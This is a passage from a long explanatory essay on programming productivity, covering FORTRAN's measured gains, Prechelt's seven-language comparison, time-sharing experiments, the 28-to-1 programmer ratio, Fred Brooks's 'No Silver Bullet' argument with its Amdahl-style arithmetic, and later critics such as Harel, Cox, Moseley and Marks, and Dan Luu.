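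V, a fairly new programming language, shows how large the effect can be. Its compiler can either produce machine code directly, with hardly any optimisation, or translate the program into C and have Clang compile that. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, the test program took about 3,200 seconds the first way and 270 the second. Most of this twelvefold speed-up came from Clang's optimiser, which was written by people other than V's designers.

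Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, has argued that optimisers matter less than this suggests, because nearly all code either runs so often that people should tune it by hand or so rarely that its speed is irrelevant. John Regehr replied in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome* that people who can tune code well are scarce and expensive, and that hand-tuned code costs more to maintain. If a compiler makes code 50 per cent faster, much less of it needs tuning by hand.

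None of the tests above would detect this benefit. They compile the same source code with different compilers and time the result, so they don't measure whether a compiler lets someone write a shorter or clearer program.

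## How much did high-level languages and interactive computing raise productivity?

Compilers have probably helped programmers most by letting them write less. According to the best records of the time, FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, cut the cost of coding and debugging to about a quarter of what it was in assembly. The evidence for later languages and interactive computing mostly points to smaller gains.

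### What FORTRAN removed

Before 1954, programmers wrote almost everything in machine code or assembly. Their computers often had no instructions for floating-point arithmetic or for stepping through a list of numbers, so programmers had to build these operations out of simpler ones. Some "automatic programming" systems did this for them, but made programs run five to ten times slower. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that experience with these slow systems had helped convince programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming.

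One of the main arguments John Backus of IBM made for FORTRAN was economic. A computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of a centre's spending, and cheaper computers would increase that share.

The FORTRAN project aimed to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been, according to *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957). The project took 18 person-years. For more than two years, the team kept expecting to finish the compiler in about six months.

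A FORTRAN programmer could write a formula much as it appears in a textbook. This statement computes one solution of a quadratic equation:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

In assembly, the programmer would have had to order the operations, choose where to store each intermediate result, and call the square-root routine. The FORTRAN compiler did all of this. It also generated code that computed B/2.0 only once, although the formula contains it twice.

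Backus thought designing the language was the easy part. FORTRAN was for IBM's new 704 computer, whose built-in floating-point arithmetic was about ten times as fast as before, so the time lost to wasted instructions would be obvious. He believed customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. Most of the compiler's complexity therefore came from optimisation, and Backus said no other compiler handled loops as well until the middle or late 1960s. FORTRAN illustrates Pugh's point that optimisation can make a high-level language practical.

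### What early users gained

Backus and colleagues described one job, but admitted that a single case chosen by a system's own developers is poor evidence. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The program had one error, which he found and fixed in the FORTRAN source. He guessed that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus debugging.

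The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of many jobs. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that the company's average cost per debugged instruction was about one-fourth as much with FORTRAN as with assembly. The two methods gave programs of about the same length, so the lower cost per instruction was not due to the FORTRAN compiler producing extra instructions.

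Ryckman supervised the computers at General Motors' research laboratories. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he reported that FORTRAN reduced the effort of programming and coding there by a factor of 5 to 10, excluding the time spent formulating and analysing the problem. When the laboratories counted both people and computer time, including compiling and debugging, the saving was 2.5 to 1. Direct comparisons soon became impossible because people began writing larger and more complex programs.

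FORTRAN also allowed more people to program. General Motors' laboratories had relied on 15 to 20 full-time programmers, but with FORTRAN, engineers and scientists could learn to write their own programs. Ryckman estimated that the computer workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have without FORTRAN. Some of that growth came from the extra people, so the figure overstates the productivity gain.

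### The same number of lines a day

On average, one FORTRAN statement replaced seven machine instructions, not counting library routines. It isn't obvious how much work this should save, because writing out the instructions was only part of the job. The usual answer is that programmers produce about the same number of finished lines a day in any language. If so, their output triples in a language where each line does three times as much.

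In a 1968 talk, *PL/I As a Tool*, Fernando Corbató said that programmers produced about the same number of debugged lines per day in assembly and in a compiled language. He spoke from experience, having led the development of the Multics operating system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team wrote much of Multics in PL/I, a high-level language. This was unusual because most operating system developers still thought compiled code was too slow, according to Multicians, a website about the project.

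In "Calling the Shot", a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks gives Corbató's figure as 1,200 debugged PL/I statements per person per year. Teams working in assembly on similar systems had produced roughly as many lines, but Brooks noted that each PL/I statement corresponded to three to five words of handwritten code. He thought it reasonable that the number of statements written per year stayed about the same, because every statement takes some thought and may contain errors. A rate of 1,200 statements a year is about five per working day, so typing speed can hardly have been the limit.

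Brooks's *Notes and References* mention two more results. W. M. Taliaffero reported that productivity was constant at 2,400 statements a year in assembly, Fortran and Cobol. E. A. Nelson found that high-level languages made programmers three times as productive, though the results varied widely.

The rule seems to be approximate. If a FORTRAN statement had cost no more than an assembly instruction, the cost per instruction would have fallen to a seventh. It fell to a quarter, so each FORTRAN statement cost about 1.75 times as much as an assembly instruction. This figure is rough because the two averages come from different sets of programs. The teaching example in the first section departs further from the rule, since its C programmer wrote fewer than half as many lines a month as the assembly programmer. Programs need design and testing in any language, and a statement that does more may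 also take more thought.

### One task in seven languages

Prechelt (2000), in *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages*, analysed 80 programs written for the same task, which was to turn telephone numbers into words using a dictionary and a fixed code that assigns letters to digits. Programmers took a median of 10.0 hours in C, C++ or Java, and 3.1 hours in the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx or Tcl, which leave fewer details to the programmer. The text of the C, C++ and Java programs was typically two to three times as long, and Prechelt found no clear difference in reliability.

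Programmers wrote a similar number of lines per hour in most of the languages, although the Java programmers wrote fewer than the scripting group. This is weak support for the constant-lines rule, because Prechelt had assumed the rule to check his data. He had measured the working times of the C, C++ and Java programmers, who were master's students, but the scripting programmers were volunteers from the internet who reported their own hours. Some of them had read the task days before they started counting. Prechelt took their plausible number of lines per hour as a sign that they had reported their hours fairly, so the same figures aren't independent evidence for the rule. Several popular methods of estimating software costs also assume the rule, so their estimates can't confirm it either.

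Most of the scripting programmers stored the dictionary in an associative array, a ready-made table that finds an entry from its key, in this case a string of digits. None of the C, C++ and Java programmers did, even though the Java and C++ libraries included such a table, and many built their own search structure. So part of the time saved came from an existing component that the scripting languages made easy to use. Prechelt concluded that scripting had roughly halved the work on this task, but doubted that the advantage would be as large on other tasks.

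### Time-sharing against batch processing

In the 1960s, many programmers used batch processing, which meant handing in a program and waiting, often for hours, to see what it did. An alternative, time-sharing, switched a computer between users at separate terminals so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Critics said that time-sharing wasted computing power and made programmers careless.

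Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, tested the effect of interactive debugging on twelve professional programmers with an average of seven years' experience. Each wrote one program to interpret algebraic equations and another to find the path through a 400-cell maze. They debugged one program at a terminal and the other by submitting each run and waiting two hours for the result.

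| Average per programmer | Time-sharing | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, hours of debugging | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Maze, hours of debugging | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Algebra, seconds of processor time | 1,266 | 907 |
| Maze, seconds of processor time | 229 | 191 |

Programmers debugged the algebra program about 1.5 times as fast with time-sharing, and the maze program three times as fast. With so few programmers, the difference in hours was statistically significant only after the researchers transformed the data and adjusted for each programmer's coding skill. The difference in processor time was never significant. The batch hours include the two-hour waits, when programmers could have done something else, so time-sharing probably saved less effort than the table suggests.

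A second experiment, with nine trainees, weakly suggests that the benefit went beyond shorter waits. The trainees without interactive access usually waited minutes, not hours, yet Sackman and colleagues, in the published 1968 version of their paper, say the interactive system's advantage was considerably larger than the waiting time. This may be because a programmer who never has to stop doesn't need to "warm up" to the problem again. But the evidence is weak, because the difference in debugging hours was significant only at the 0.13 level.

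The experiment may also have understated what a good interactive system could do. In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, Lampson pointed out that the interactive system in the first experiment was crude. Changing a line of a large program meant recompiling all of it, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal, while a better system would need about 10 seconds. He put the price of computer time at about $350 an hour and that of a programmer's time at $10 an hour or more. At those prices, the extra processor time for the algebra program cost about $35, and the programmer hours saved were worth about $157.

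### The 28-to-1 programmer

People remember the experiment mainly for the differences it found between programmers. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. Sackman and colleagues thought such differences might matter more than the choice between time-sharing and batch processing, and many later writers quoted the ratio as a measure of how much programmers differ.

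In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey objected that these two programmers had worked under different conditions. The slower one wrote in machine language and used batch processing, while the faster one wrote in a high-level language and used time-sharing. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed only a 5-to-1 range to the programmers themselves.

*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) reduced the 28 to 1 ratio between the worst and best programmers to 14 to 1 by separating time-sharing from batch, and to 9.5 to 1 by also leaving out people who had written in assembly. Prechelt also argued against comparing the best with the worst, since the ratio tends to grow as more people take part. He collected working times from 61 experiments or parts of experiments and found that a typical programmer in the slower half took about twice as long as a typical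 one in the faster half.

These studies attribute gains of about a factor of two to scripting languages or time-sharing. A few unusually good programmers in one group could easily produce a difference that large, which could then be mistaken for the effect of a better tool.

### Why later steps gained less

The evidence for these gains varies in quality:

| Change | Reported gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
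| Assembly to FORTRAN | 4 times, by cost per debugged instruction | One company's records |
| Assembly to FORTRAN | 2.5 times, by cost of programming and computer time | General Motors' own studies |
| Assembly to PL/I | 3 to 5 times, by work done per statement | Brooks's estimate |
| C, C++ or Java to scripting | At least 2 times, by hours worked | One task, with some self-reported times |
| Batch to time-sharing | 1.5 to 3 times, by hours of debugging | Experiment with twelve people |

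Only the last row comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people to the alternatives. Brooks's later figure of "at least a factor of five" for high-level languages is also an expert's judgement.

Some decline in the gains was likely, because a language speeds up only part of the job. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 75 on coding and debugging and 25 on deciding what the program should do. A language that makes coding and debugging four times as fast cuts the total to 44 hours, so the whole job goes 2.3 times as fast. A second fourfold improvement cuts it to 30 hours, a gain of 1.5 times, and a third to 26, a gain of only 1.1. Further improvements could never bring it below 25 hours. Time-sharing has a similar limit, because there is no more waiting to remove once the computer answers immediately.

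Backus, by contrast, came to think that FORTRAN and its successors were all elaborations of one weak style of programming, which forced people to think about the computer's memory one word at a time. He wrote that far more powerful languages would already be in use if anyone had found a way to make them run efficiently enough. If he was right, the gains shrank partly because later languages differed too little from FORTRAN.

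The 25 hours are not necessarily fixed either. By 1958, people were using FORTRAN to write a program that played chess and another that proved geometry theorems. Some of them told Backus that the work would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to deal with machine code.

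## Why did Fred Brooks expect no tenfold gain from any single tool?

Fred Brooks thought that by the 1980s programmers spent most of their time deciding what a program should do. Earlier tools had already removed much of the other work, and what remained was too small a share of the job for any one tool to bring a tenfold gain.

Brooks's argument grew out of his work chairing a task force on military software for the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force had to explain, among other things, why software cost so much. Its report (Defense Science Board, 1987) put spending on software for critical military systems at about $9 billion in 1985, with projections of $30 billion a year by 1990. Brooks had presented his argument a year before the report, at a conference in Dublin.

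### The claim

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) wrote that no single development in technology or management "by itself promises even one order-of-magnitude improvement within a decade" in productivity, reliability or simplicity. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The title comes from werewolf legends, in which only a silver bullet can kill the monster. Brooks compared software projects to werewolves because they can seem harmless at first and then run late and over budget.

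Brooks also expected the many improvements already under way to bring a tenfold gain together, if people worked on them persistently, but many readers missed this more hopeful forecast. His task force thought the improvements should do so "easily" within ten years, but that a hundredfold gain was unlikely. Five separate improvements of 60 per cent each would be enough for a tenfold gain, since 1.6 to the fifth power is 10.5. By 1995 Brooks thought his forecast had been, if anything, too optimistic.

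A tenfold gain in ten years is about 26 per cent a year, far above the 4 per cent that Proebsting estimated for compilers. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks later explained that he chose a decade because nobody predicts well beyond that, and because advocates of new methods were promising quick results. He thought a tenfold gain over 40 years, or about 6 per cent a year, would "hardly" be magical.

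Brooks did not say how to measure productivity, and later admitted that productivity figures were hard to define and find. His argument is about how long a given task takes, so a tenfold gain would mean producing the same software with a tenth of the effort.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks took the distinction between essential and accidental difficulty from Aristotle. The essential part of building software is working out a set of interlocking concepts: the data, how the data items relate, and the steps for processing them. Expressing those concepts and running them on a machine is accidental, meaning incidental rather than due to chance. Brooks got the idea of applying this distinction to software from his wife, Nancy Greenwood Brooks, who had used it in a paper on teaching the violin.

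For the heating controller in the first section, someone has to decide when the boiler comes on, how long it must rest before restarting, and what happens if the temperature sensor fails. Those decisions are the same in assembly and in C, so they are essential. Choosing registers and waiting for the compiler are accidental. Errors can be of either kind. Forgetting that the sensor might fail is a conceptual error, while writing a value to the wrong place in memory is an error of expression. Brooks thought conceptual errors were a much more serious problem in most systems.

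He gave four reasons why the essential part would always be hard, the first of which was complexity. Programmers usually merge parts of a program that are alike into one function, so a larger program has more distinct parts, and these interact. A controller with ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, and one with twenty has more than a million, too many for anyone to think through. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, mentions a space shuttle flight that could not start because, despite extensive testing, its software had run into the wrong combination of sequences.

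The second was conformity. Physicists can hope to find simple laws behind complicated phenomena, but programmers have to follow rules that many people made for their own reasons. A payroll program, for example, might have to handle two regions that round tax differently and a bank that accepts only its own file format. Redesigning the program can't make those rules simpler.

Software also has to keep changing. Manufacturers rarely alter a car after they sell it, but users of a successful program want it to do new things, and the program often stays in use longer than the computer it was written for. David Parnas, who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, described programmers travelling by helicopter to modify software on Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

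The last reason was invisibility. A client can see on a floor plan that a bedroom has no door, but software has no physical shape to draw. One diagram of the payroll program could show which functions call which, another how salary data moves between them, and a third what happens in what order. Overlaying the three would probably produce an unreadable tangle. Brooks thought this made it harder for designers to design software and to explain their ideas to each other.

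### The arithmetic

Suppose a share *a* of the work on a program is accidental, and a new tool makes that part *s* times as fast. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the accidental part now takes *a*/*s*, and the essential part still takes 1 − *a*. The overall gain is the old time divided by the new:

```
gain = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)
```

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Wolfram's *Amdahl's Law* gives the same formula. Gene Amdahl presented the idea in 1967, and according to Wikipedia's *Amdahl's law*, people often use it to predict how much extra processors will speed up a program. Brooks used a more general version, in which the time for a job is the sum of the times for its parts.

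| Accidental share of the work | Gain if the tool makes it 5 times as fast | Gain if the tool makes it 10 times as fast | Gain if the tool removes it entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |

For example, if 80 per cent of the work is accidental and a tool makes it five times as fast, the new time is 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 of the original, a gain of about 2.8. The last column is the upper limit, 1/(1 − *a*). If half the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it can only double productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes up at least 90 per cent of the time, and at exactly 90 per cent the tool would have to remove all of it.

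The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the earlier work was accidental. Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain. Because no tool can improve productivity by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *a*), a fivefold gain means that at least 80 per cent of the earlier work was accidental, and more if the new languages left some accidental work behind. Suppose a job in assembly took 100 hours, of which 90 were accidental, and a high-level language cut the total to 20. Only 10 of the remaining 20 hours are accidental, so a later tool can at most double productivity.

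This inference holds only if the fivefold gain applies to the whole job, and Brooks didn't say whether it did. Ryckman's reported gain of 5 to 10 times at General Motors, for instance, left out the time spent analysing the problem. The task force's estimates are harder to believe. They were a tenfold gain from high-level languages, two to five times from time-sharing, and at least double from programming environments such as Unix. Together these multiply to at least 40 times, which would mean that programmers in the early 1950s spent no more than about 2.5 per cent of their time on essential work. More likely, some of the estimates were too high or applied to only part of the job.

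Brooks's conclusion depends on how much of the work of building software was accidental in 1986, not on those older figures. He had not measured that share. In 1995 he put it at half or less, and said that this was only his opinion.

### Better ways to express and check programs

Brooks thought each of the big earlier advances had a natural limit. A language can at most provide every concept the programmer wants to use. Time-sharing can cut the computer's response time to about a tenth of a second, below which people don't notice the difference. Unix gave programs common file formats, so one program could use another's output, but programmers could solve that problem only once.

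Brooks then went through the developments that others were proposing as silver bullets, and he liked several of them. One was Ada, a language the Pentagon had created as a standard for its critical systems. He regarded it as just another high-level language, and thought the largest gain from such languages had come when programmers first stopped having to handle the machine's details. He expected Ada to help mainly because organisations that switched to it would be led to train their programmers in modern design. His task force still urged the Pentagon to commit to Ada "vigorously and wholeheartedly".

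Brooks was more hopeful about object-oriented programming. It lets a programmer define a kind of data, such as a bank account, by the operations allowed on it, while hiding how the computer stores it. The programmer can also extend existing kinds of data to make new ones. Both features let programmers express a design with less clutter, but the design itself is as complicated as before. Brooks reasoned that object-oriented programming could bring a tenfold gain only if the clutter accounted for nine-tenths of the work, which he doubted.

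Graphical programming, in which people draw programs instead of typing them, impressed Brooks least. Its supporters noted how much graphics had helped chip designers, but Brooks replied that a drawing can resemble a chip because a chip is flat and layered, while a program has no such shape. He added that programmers drew flowcharts after writing their programs, which suggested that the charts were little use for design. His complaint that screens were too small has dated, but his argument about shape doesn't depend on screen size.

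Brooks expected only marginal gains from better programming environments, because their designers had already solved the problems whose solutions helped most. An editor built for a specific programming language would at most prevent syntax errors and simple mistakes of meaning. Databases for tracking a program's many details across a team seemed more promising to him. Faster workstations wouldn't help much, since programmers would still spend most of their day thinking even if machines were ten times faster.

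Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Brooks thought it would be important for software such as the core of a secure operating system, but it took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs. The proofs Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. A proof also can't show that the specification is right. If the specification for the heating controller sets the boiler to shut off at 90 degrees when the safe limit is 70, a program can be proved correct and still let the boiler overheat. Brooks considered writing a complete and consistent specification the hardest part of building software.

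### Expert systems and automatic programming

Many people expected artificial intelligence to provide the breakthrough. Brooks adopted Parnas's view that the term could mean either any use of computers for problems that had previously required human intelligence, or a particular technique based on rules taken from human experts.

Work of the first kind included speech and image recognition. Brooks couldn't see how either would make much difference to programmers, because the hard thing about building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it." A programmer who could dictate the code for the heating controller would still have to decide what the controller should do when the sensor failed.

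The rule-based programs were called expert systems, and Brooks imagined one that gave advice on testing. At first it would work like a pilot's checklist, suggesting possible causes of a fault, and its suggestions would become more specific as people added rules about the program. The hard part was getting the rules, which required experts who could explain the reasons for what they did. Brooks thought the main benefit would be to give inexperienced programmers some of the knowledge of the best ones. He considered that important because the gap between the best practice and the average was very wide.

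Parnas was much harsher. He found that rules taken from people were inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that programs built from them were hard to predict. He had read that the system everyone cited as a success, which worked out configurations for VAX computers, had become a nightmare to maintain.

Automatic programming meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. Parnas had heard people promise it throughout his career, and called it "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". In the oldest paper he knew on the subject, written in the 1940s, Saul Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible. Gorn's system was what programmers now call an assembler. The programmer would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes in a paper tape. People later called FORTRAN automatic programming too.

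Parnas argued that writing a specification is already programming if the specification describes the method for solving a problem. If it describes only the desired result, the computer usually generates a very inefficient program. People make mistakes in both kinds of specification.

David Parnas was thinking of the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. He had resigned from a panel advising on it in June 1985. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, though nobody knew beforehand what either would look like. Nobody could therefore write a specification they could trust, so a tool that turned specifications into programs would not help.

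Brooks accepted that there were exceptions. Programmers routinely used generators to produce sorting programs, and some systems could generate programs to solve differential equations. A few numbers were enough to describe each problem, there were many known methods of solving it, and researchers had worked out explicit rules for choosing between them. He thought most software had none of these advantages, and found it hard to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary programs.

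### What Brooks recommended instead

Since expressing programs more easily could bring only limited gains, Brooks favoured methods that reduced or improved the essential work. The most radical was to buy software instead of writing it. A $100,000 package cost about as much as one programmer for a year and was available immediately. He also argued that selling *n* copies of a program multiplied its developers' productivity by *n*, so by this measure any program with ten customers brings a tenfold gain, even though its developers work no faster.

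Companies once refused to buy standard payroll programs because they thought their needs were too specialised. Brooks thought they changed their minds more because computers became cheaper than because the packages improved. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer might pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, an eighth of the machine's price. For the buyer of a $50,000 office computer in the 1980s, the same program would have cost five times as much as the machine, so such buyers changed their payroll procedures to suit the package.

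For software that people still had to write, Brooks recommended prototypes, early versions that perform a system's main functions but ignore most exceptions and may run slowly. He argued that clients usually don't know exactly what they want and can't specify a modern system fully and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Pentagon procurement was based on the opposite assumption, calling for a formal specification first and then bids to build the system. According to the task force, one directive essentially prohibited early prototyping.

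Brooks also wanted programmers to "grow" software step by step, an approach he credited to Harlan Mills. The team first gets a skeleton of the system running with dummy functions, then replaces them one at a time with real ones. The team always has a working program, and users can try it early. Brooks reported that student teams in his classes produced much more complex programs in four months this way than they could by building everything before running it, but he based this on his impression as a teacher and gave no measurements.

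The Pentagon was slow to follow this advice. A later Defense Science Board task force report, *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems*, again recommended continuous iterative development. Defense One (2019) reported that another Pentagon study largely repeated earlier ones, particularly the report from Brooks's task force.

Brooks thought the most important single effort was to develop great designers. He believed good methods could turn poor designs into good ones, but great designs came from one or a few exceptional people. He contrasted Unix, Pascal and Fortran, which had passionate fans, with Cobol and PL/I. He wrote that organisations should identify talented designers early, give each one a mentor and a career plan, and treat them as well as they treat top managers, including in the size of their offices.

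Brooks estimated the difference between great and average designers as nearly tenfold. In the 1987 reprint of *No Silver Bullet*, he wrote that "study after study" showed the superiority of the best designers, but he cited only one, an experiment by Sackman and colleagues. Its 28-to-1 ratio compared the best programmer with the worst, not the average, and Dickey and Prechelt later revised it sharply downward.

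## Is the line between essential and accidental difficulty sound?

Most of Brooks's critics accepted his arithmetic but questioned whether programmers' work divides neatly into essential and accidental parts, and whether the accidental part was as small as he thought. Brooks answered the early critics in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, a chapter he added to the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*. His distinction works reasonably well for sorting particular pieces of work, but less well for setting a limit on what tools can achieve, because that limit depends on which work one counts as essential.

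### The same essay in 1952

In *Biting the silver bullet* (1992), the computer scientist David Harel replied to Brooks and Parnas, whose papers he found too bleak. He imagined Brooks making the same claims in 1952. He supposed that programmers then worked alone on programs of 100 to 200 lines, which they found as formidable as people in 1986 found large systems. Over the next 25 years, such programs became about ten times easier to write. The 1952 essay would have been wrong, so Harel doubted that anyone could usefully separate essence from accident.

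Brooks replied that his argument depended on when it was made, because it started from the claim that accidental difficulties no longer dominated. He could hardly imagine anyone saying that in 1952. He also thought Harel had the history wrong. In 1952 a Univac was already processing the US census with a program that about eight people had developed, and by 1955 some business programs took 50 to 100 person-years to develop.

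Brooks was right about the logic, but he had the benefit of hindsight. The people who told Grace Hopper that a computer could not write programs evidently believed skilled thought was needed for work that Brooks would later call accidental. Harel's example therefore leaves the problem that people may recognise work as accidental only after a tool has removed it.

Harel also complained that Brooks had judged each proposed silver bullet separately. Brooks answered that promoters had made extravagant claims for each one individually. Harel thought the right visual notations helped engineers think better and faster. Brooks agreed that diagrams were useful, although a system needs several and some aspects of it are hard to draw. Harel also proposed a modelling technique, the "Vanilla Framework". Brooks said that modelling addressed the essential difficulty, and he hoped the technique would prove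 revolutionary.

### Ready-made parts and avoidable errors

Brad Cox (1990), in *There Is a Silver Bullet*, argued that the silver bullet was a change of culture in which programmers would stop building everything from scratch and buy interchangeable parts from specialist suppliers. He pointed out that nobody building a house would buy a plumbing system made entirely of custom parts. He also compared programmers to the gunsmiths of colonial America, who cut each part to fit. Interchangeable gun parts were far more expensive at first, and customers, above all the US War Department, had to push for them for nearly 50 years.

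Cox had an interest in the matter, since he had co-founded a company that sold software components. But he acknowledged that the company had found it hard to design parts that were both useful and reusable, to document them, and to keep them working on new machines. It had also struggled to sell them to programmers who preferred not to rely on other people's work.

Brooks "enthusiastically" agreed that components addressed the essential difficulties, because a programmer who uses a finished part doesn't have to work out the concepts inside it. But he thought Cox had misread him on two points. The first was Cox's claim that Brooks blamed the essential difficulties on a deficiency in how programmers worked. This may have been a slip in wording, because in a later version, *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?*, the same sentence links the deficiency to accidental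 difficulty, as Brooks did.

The second misreading matters more. Cox and others took Brooks to mean that nothing could reduce the essential difficulties, but he had said only that they were inherent in the software. For example, someone has to decide how a payroll program rounds tax, but a thousand companies can reuse that decision instead of each making their own.

Capers Jones, who gathered data on software projects, told Brooks to focus on quality and let productivity follow. He argued that late and costly projects spend most of their extra time finding and fixing errors, and he found a strong correlation between poor quality control and schedule disasters. Brooks believed him, but noted Barry Boehm's observation that productivity drops again when a team pursues extreme quality, as IBM did for the space shuttle. Part of the correlation may exist because well-run organisations are good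 at both quality control and scheduling.

Jones's point applies to both of Brooks's categories, essential and accidental difficulty, because preventing conceptual errors also saves time. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, including 300 spent repairing conceptual mistakes that a 20-hour design review would have caught. With the review, the project takes 720 hours, which is 28 per cent less, even though the team hasn't removed any accidental work.

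### Complexity that users never asked for

In *Out of the Tar Pit* (2006), Ben Moseley and Peter Marks agreed with Brooks that complexity was the main obstacle in large systems, but thought much of it was avoidable. They counted complexity as essential only if it was part of the problem as users saw it. Loop counters, for example, are accidental because a user who has never heard of them can't need them.

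Their test is to imagine an ideal world in which speed doesn't matter and the programming language provides all the general support anyone could want. In that world, the team writes down precisely what the users require, and the computer runs that description directly. Anything the team no longer has to think about is accidental.

Moseley and Marks applied this criterion mainly to state, the data that a program stores and changes as it runs. A program that passes a test in one state may fail it in another. Support desks often suggest restarting a program because that returns it to a state in which it probably works.

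In the ideal world, a program would store only the information it received from outside and might need again, and would recalculate everything else. The heating controller would keep its settings and temperature readings, but not the average temperature over the past hour, which it can calculate from the readings. If it stores the average, the programmer has to make sure every new reading updates it, and one missed update could leave the boiler responding to an old figure. Moseley and Marks believed that the vast majority of state in typical systems was avoidable in this sense.

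They also thought programmers spent too much effort on the order in which things happen. Most languages make a programmer put three unrelated calculations in sequence. The compiler may then do extra work to establish that the order doesn't matter, and anyone who reads the code has to work that out too.

Moseley and Marks recognised that real programs need some accidental complexity, because recalculating everything may be too slow and storing a value can be the clearest way to write a program. In a computer game, for example, an opponent's position follows from the starting positions and every move the player has made, but it is more natural to store the position. They therefore advised programmers to avoid accidental complexity where they could and to keep any that remained separate from the program's main logic. They admitted that the boundary was "fuzzy" in theory, because people can specify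 things that no computer can directly execute.

Moseley and Marks disagree with Brooks partly because they define the terms differently. Brooks would call deciding whether to store the average temperature essential work, because the programmer has to think it through in any language. Moseley and Marks call it accidental, because the householder only wants a warm house. In 1995 Brooks accepted that much of a program's complexity came from its implementation and not from the outside world. But his limit is about hours, and *Out of the Tar Pit* doesn't estimate how many hours the avoidable complexity adds.

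### Tasks that nobody attempted in 1986

In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, the programmer Dan Luu rejects the idea that some fixed share of a task is essential. He argues that Brooks looked at the kinds of tool he knew, decided that each had little left to offer, and was wrong about all of them. For instance, just before scripting languages became popular, Brooks thought the largest gains from programming languages were over.

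Luu's examples include version control, which tracks changes to source code. When Microsoft was building Windows 2000, more than a decade after Brooks's essay, its system couldn't properly handle separate lines of development, so engineers copied the entire source and merged the copies by hand. A team of 5,000, including 1,400 developers, could merge about 100 changes on a good day and none on a bad one. Luu thinks better tools and faster machines could have made merging at least ten times faster.

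Luu gives another example from his own job, where he wanted to analyse about 100 petabytes of data on how his employer's software used computing resources. A query needed roughly a year of processor time, but finished in minutes because it ran on many processors at once. By his rough calculation, a comparable query in 1986 would have tied up about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and by one count Cray made only 27. Nobody in 1986 would have thought of attempting the task, so Brooks could not have included its accidental difficulties in his estimate.

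Luu doubts that even 1 per cent of the complexity he faced in such work was essential. If essential complexity also took up only 1 per cent of his time, Brooks's formula would allow a hundredfold gain.

Luu also questions the boundary between languages and components. Brooks said that a bought component could reduce essential work but that a language mostly reduced accidental work. However, a language can include the same component. A lookup table like the one in Prechelt's experiment saves the programmer the same thinking whether it is part of the language or a library. This objection is hard to answer. If a language feature can remove essential work, the share of work that is accidental no longer limits how much work a language can remove.

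Luu's estimates are less convincing. They are one engineer's judgements about his own tasks, and they depend heavily on which tasks he chose. He imagined doing modern tasks with 1986 tools, which produces enormous gains because modern tools made those tasks feasible. A team using modern tools to write a 1986 payroll program would probably gain much less, since it would still have to find out how each region rounds tax.

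The gains Luu describes came from many tools over 34 years, so they are consistent with Brooks's prediction that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years. Luu considers that prediction meaningless because nobody can say what counts as a single development, and because people will use two tools if together they bring a tenfold gain. Luu's examples are better evidence against Brooks's broader view that little accidental work remained.

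### Where developers' hours go

Brooks thought his argument came down to "a question of fact" about how much effort goes into working out a program's concepts and how much into expressing them accurately. He estimated the second, accidental part at "about half or less", and said that measurement could in principle replace this estimate. He also remarked that none of his critics had put the accidental part as high as nine-tenths. Luu has since put it far higher for his own work.

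Studies of how developers spend their time come closest to measuring the two kinds of difficulty. *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, collected 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft. A later study, *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021), reports that paper's figures for a typical workday. *Time Warp*, by Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) has figures for 21 developers.

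| Developers | Coding | Meetings | Some other activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, typical workday | 17% | 15% | testing 8%, code review 5% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 11% | 12% | debugging 9%, design 6%, code review 5% |
| 21 developers, 2026 | 29% | 17% | debugging 14%, running tests 10% |

The meetings figure for 2024 includes other communication.

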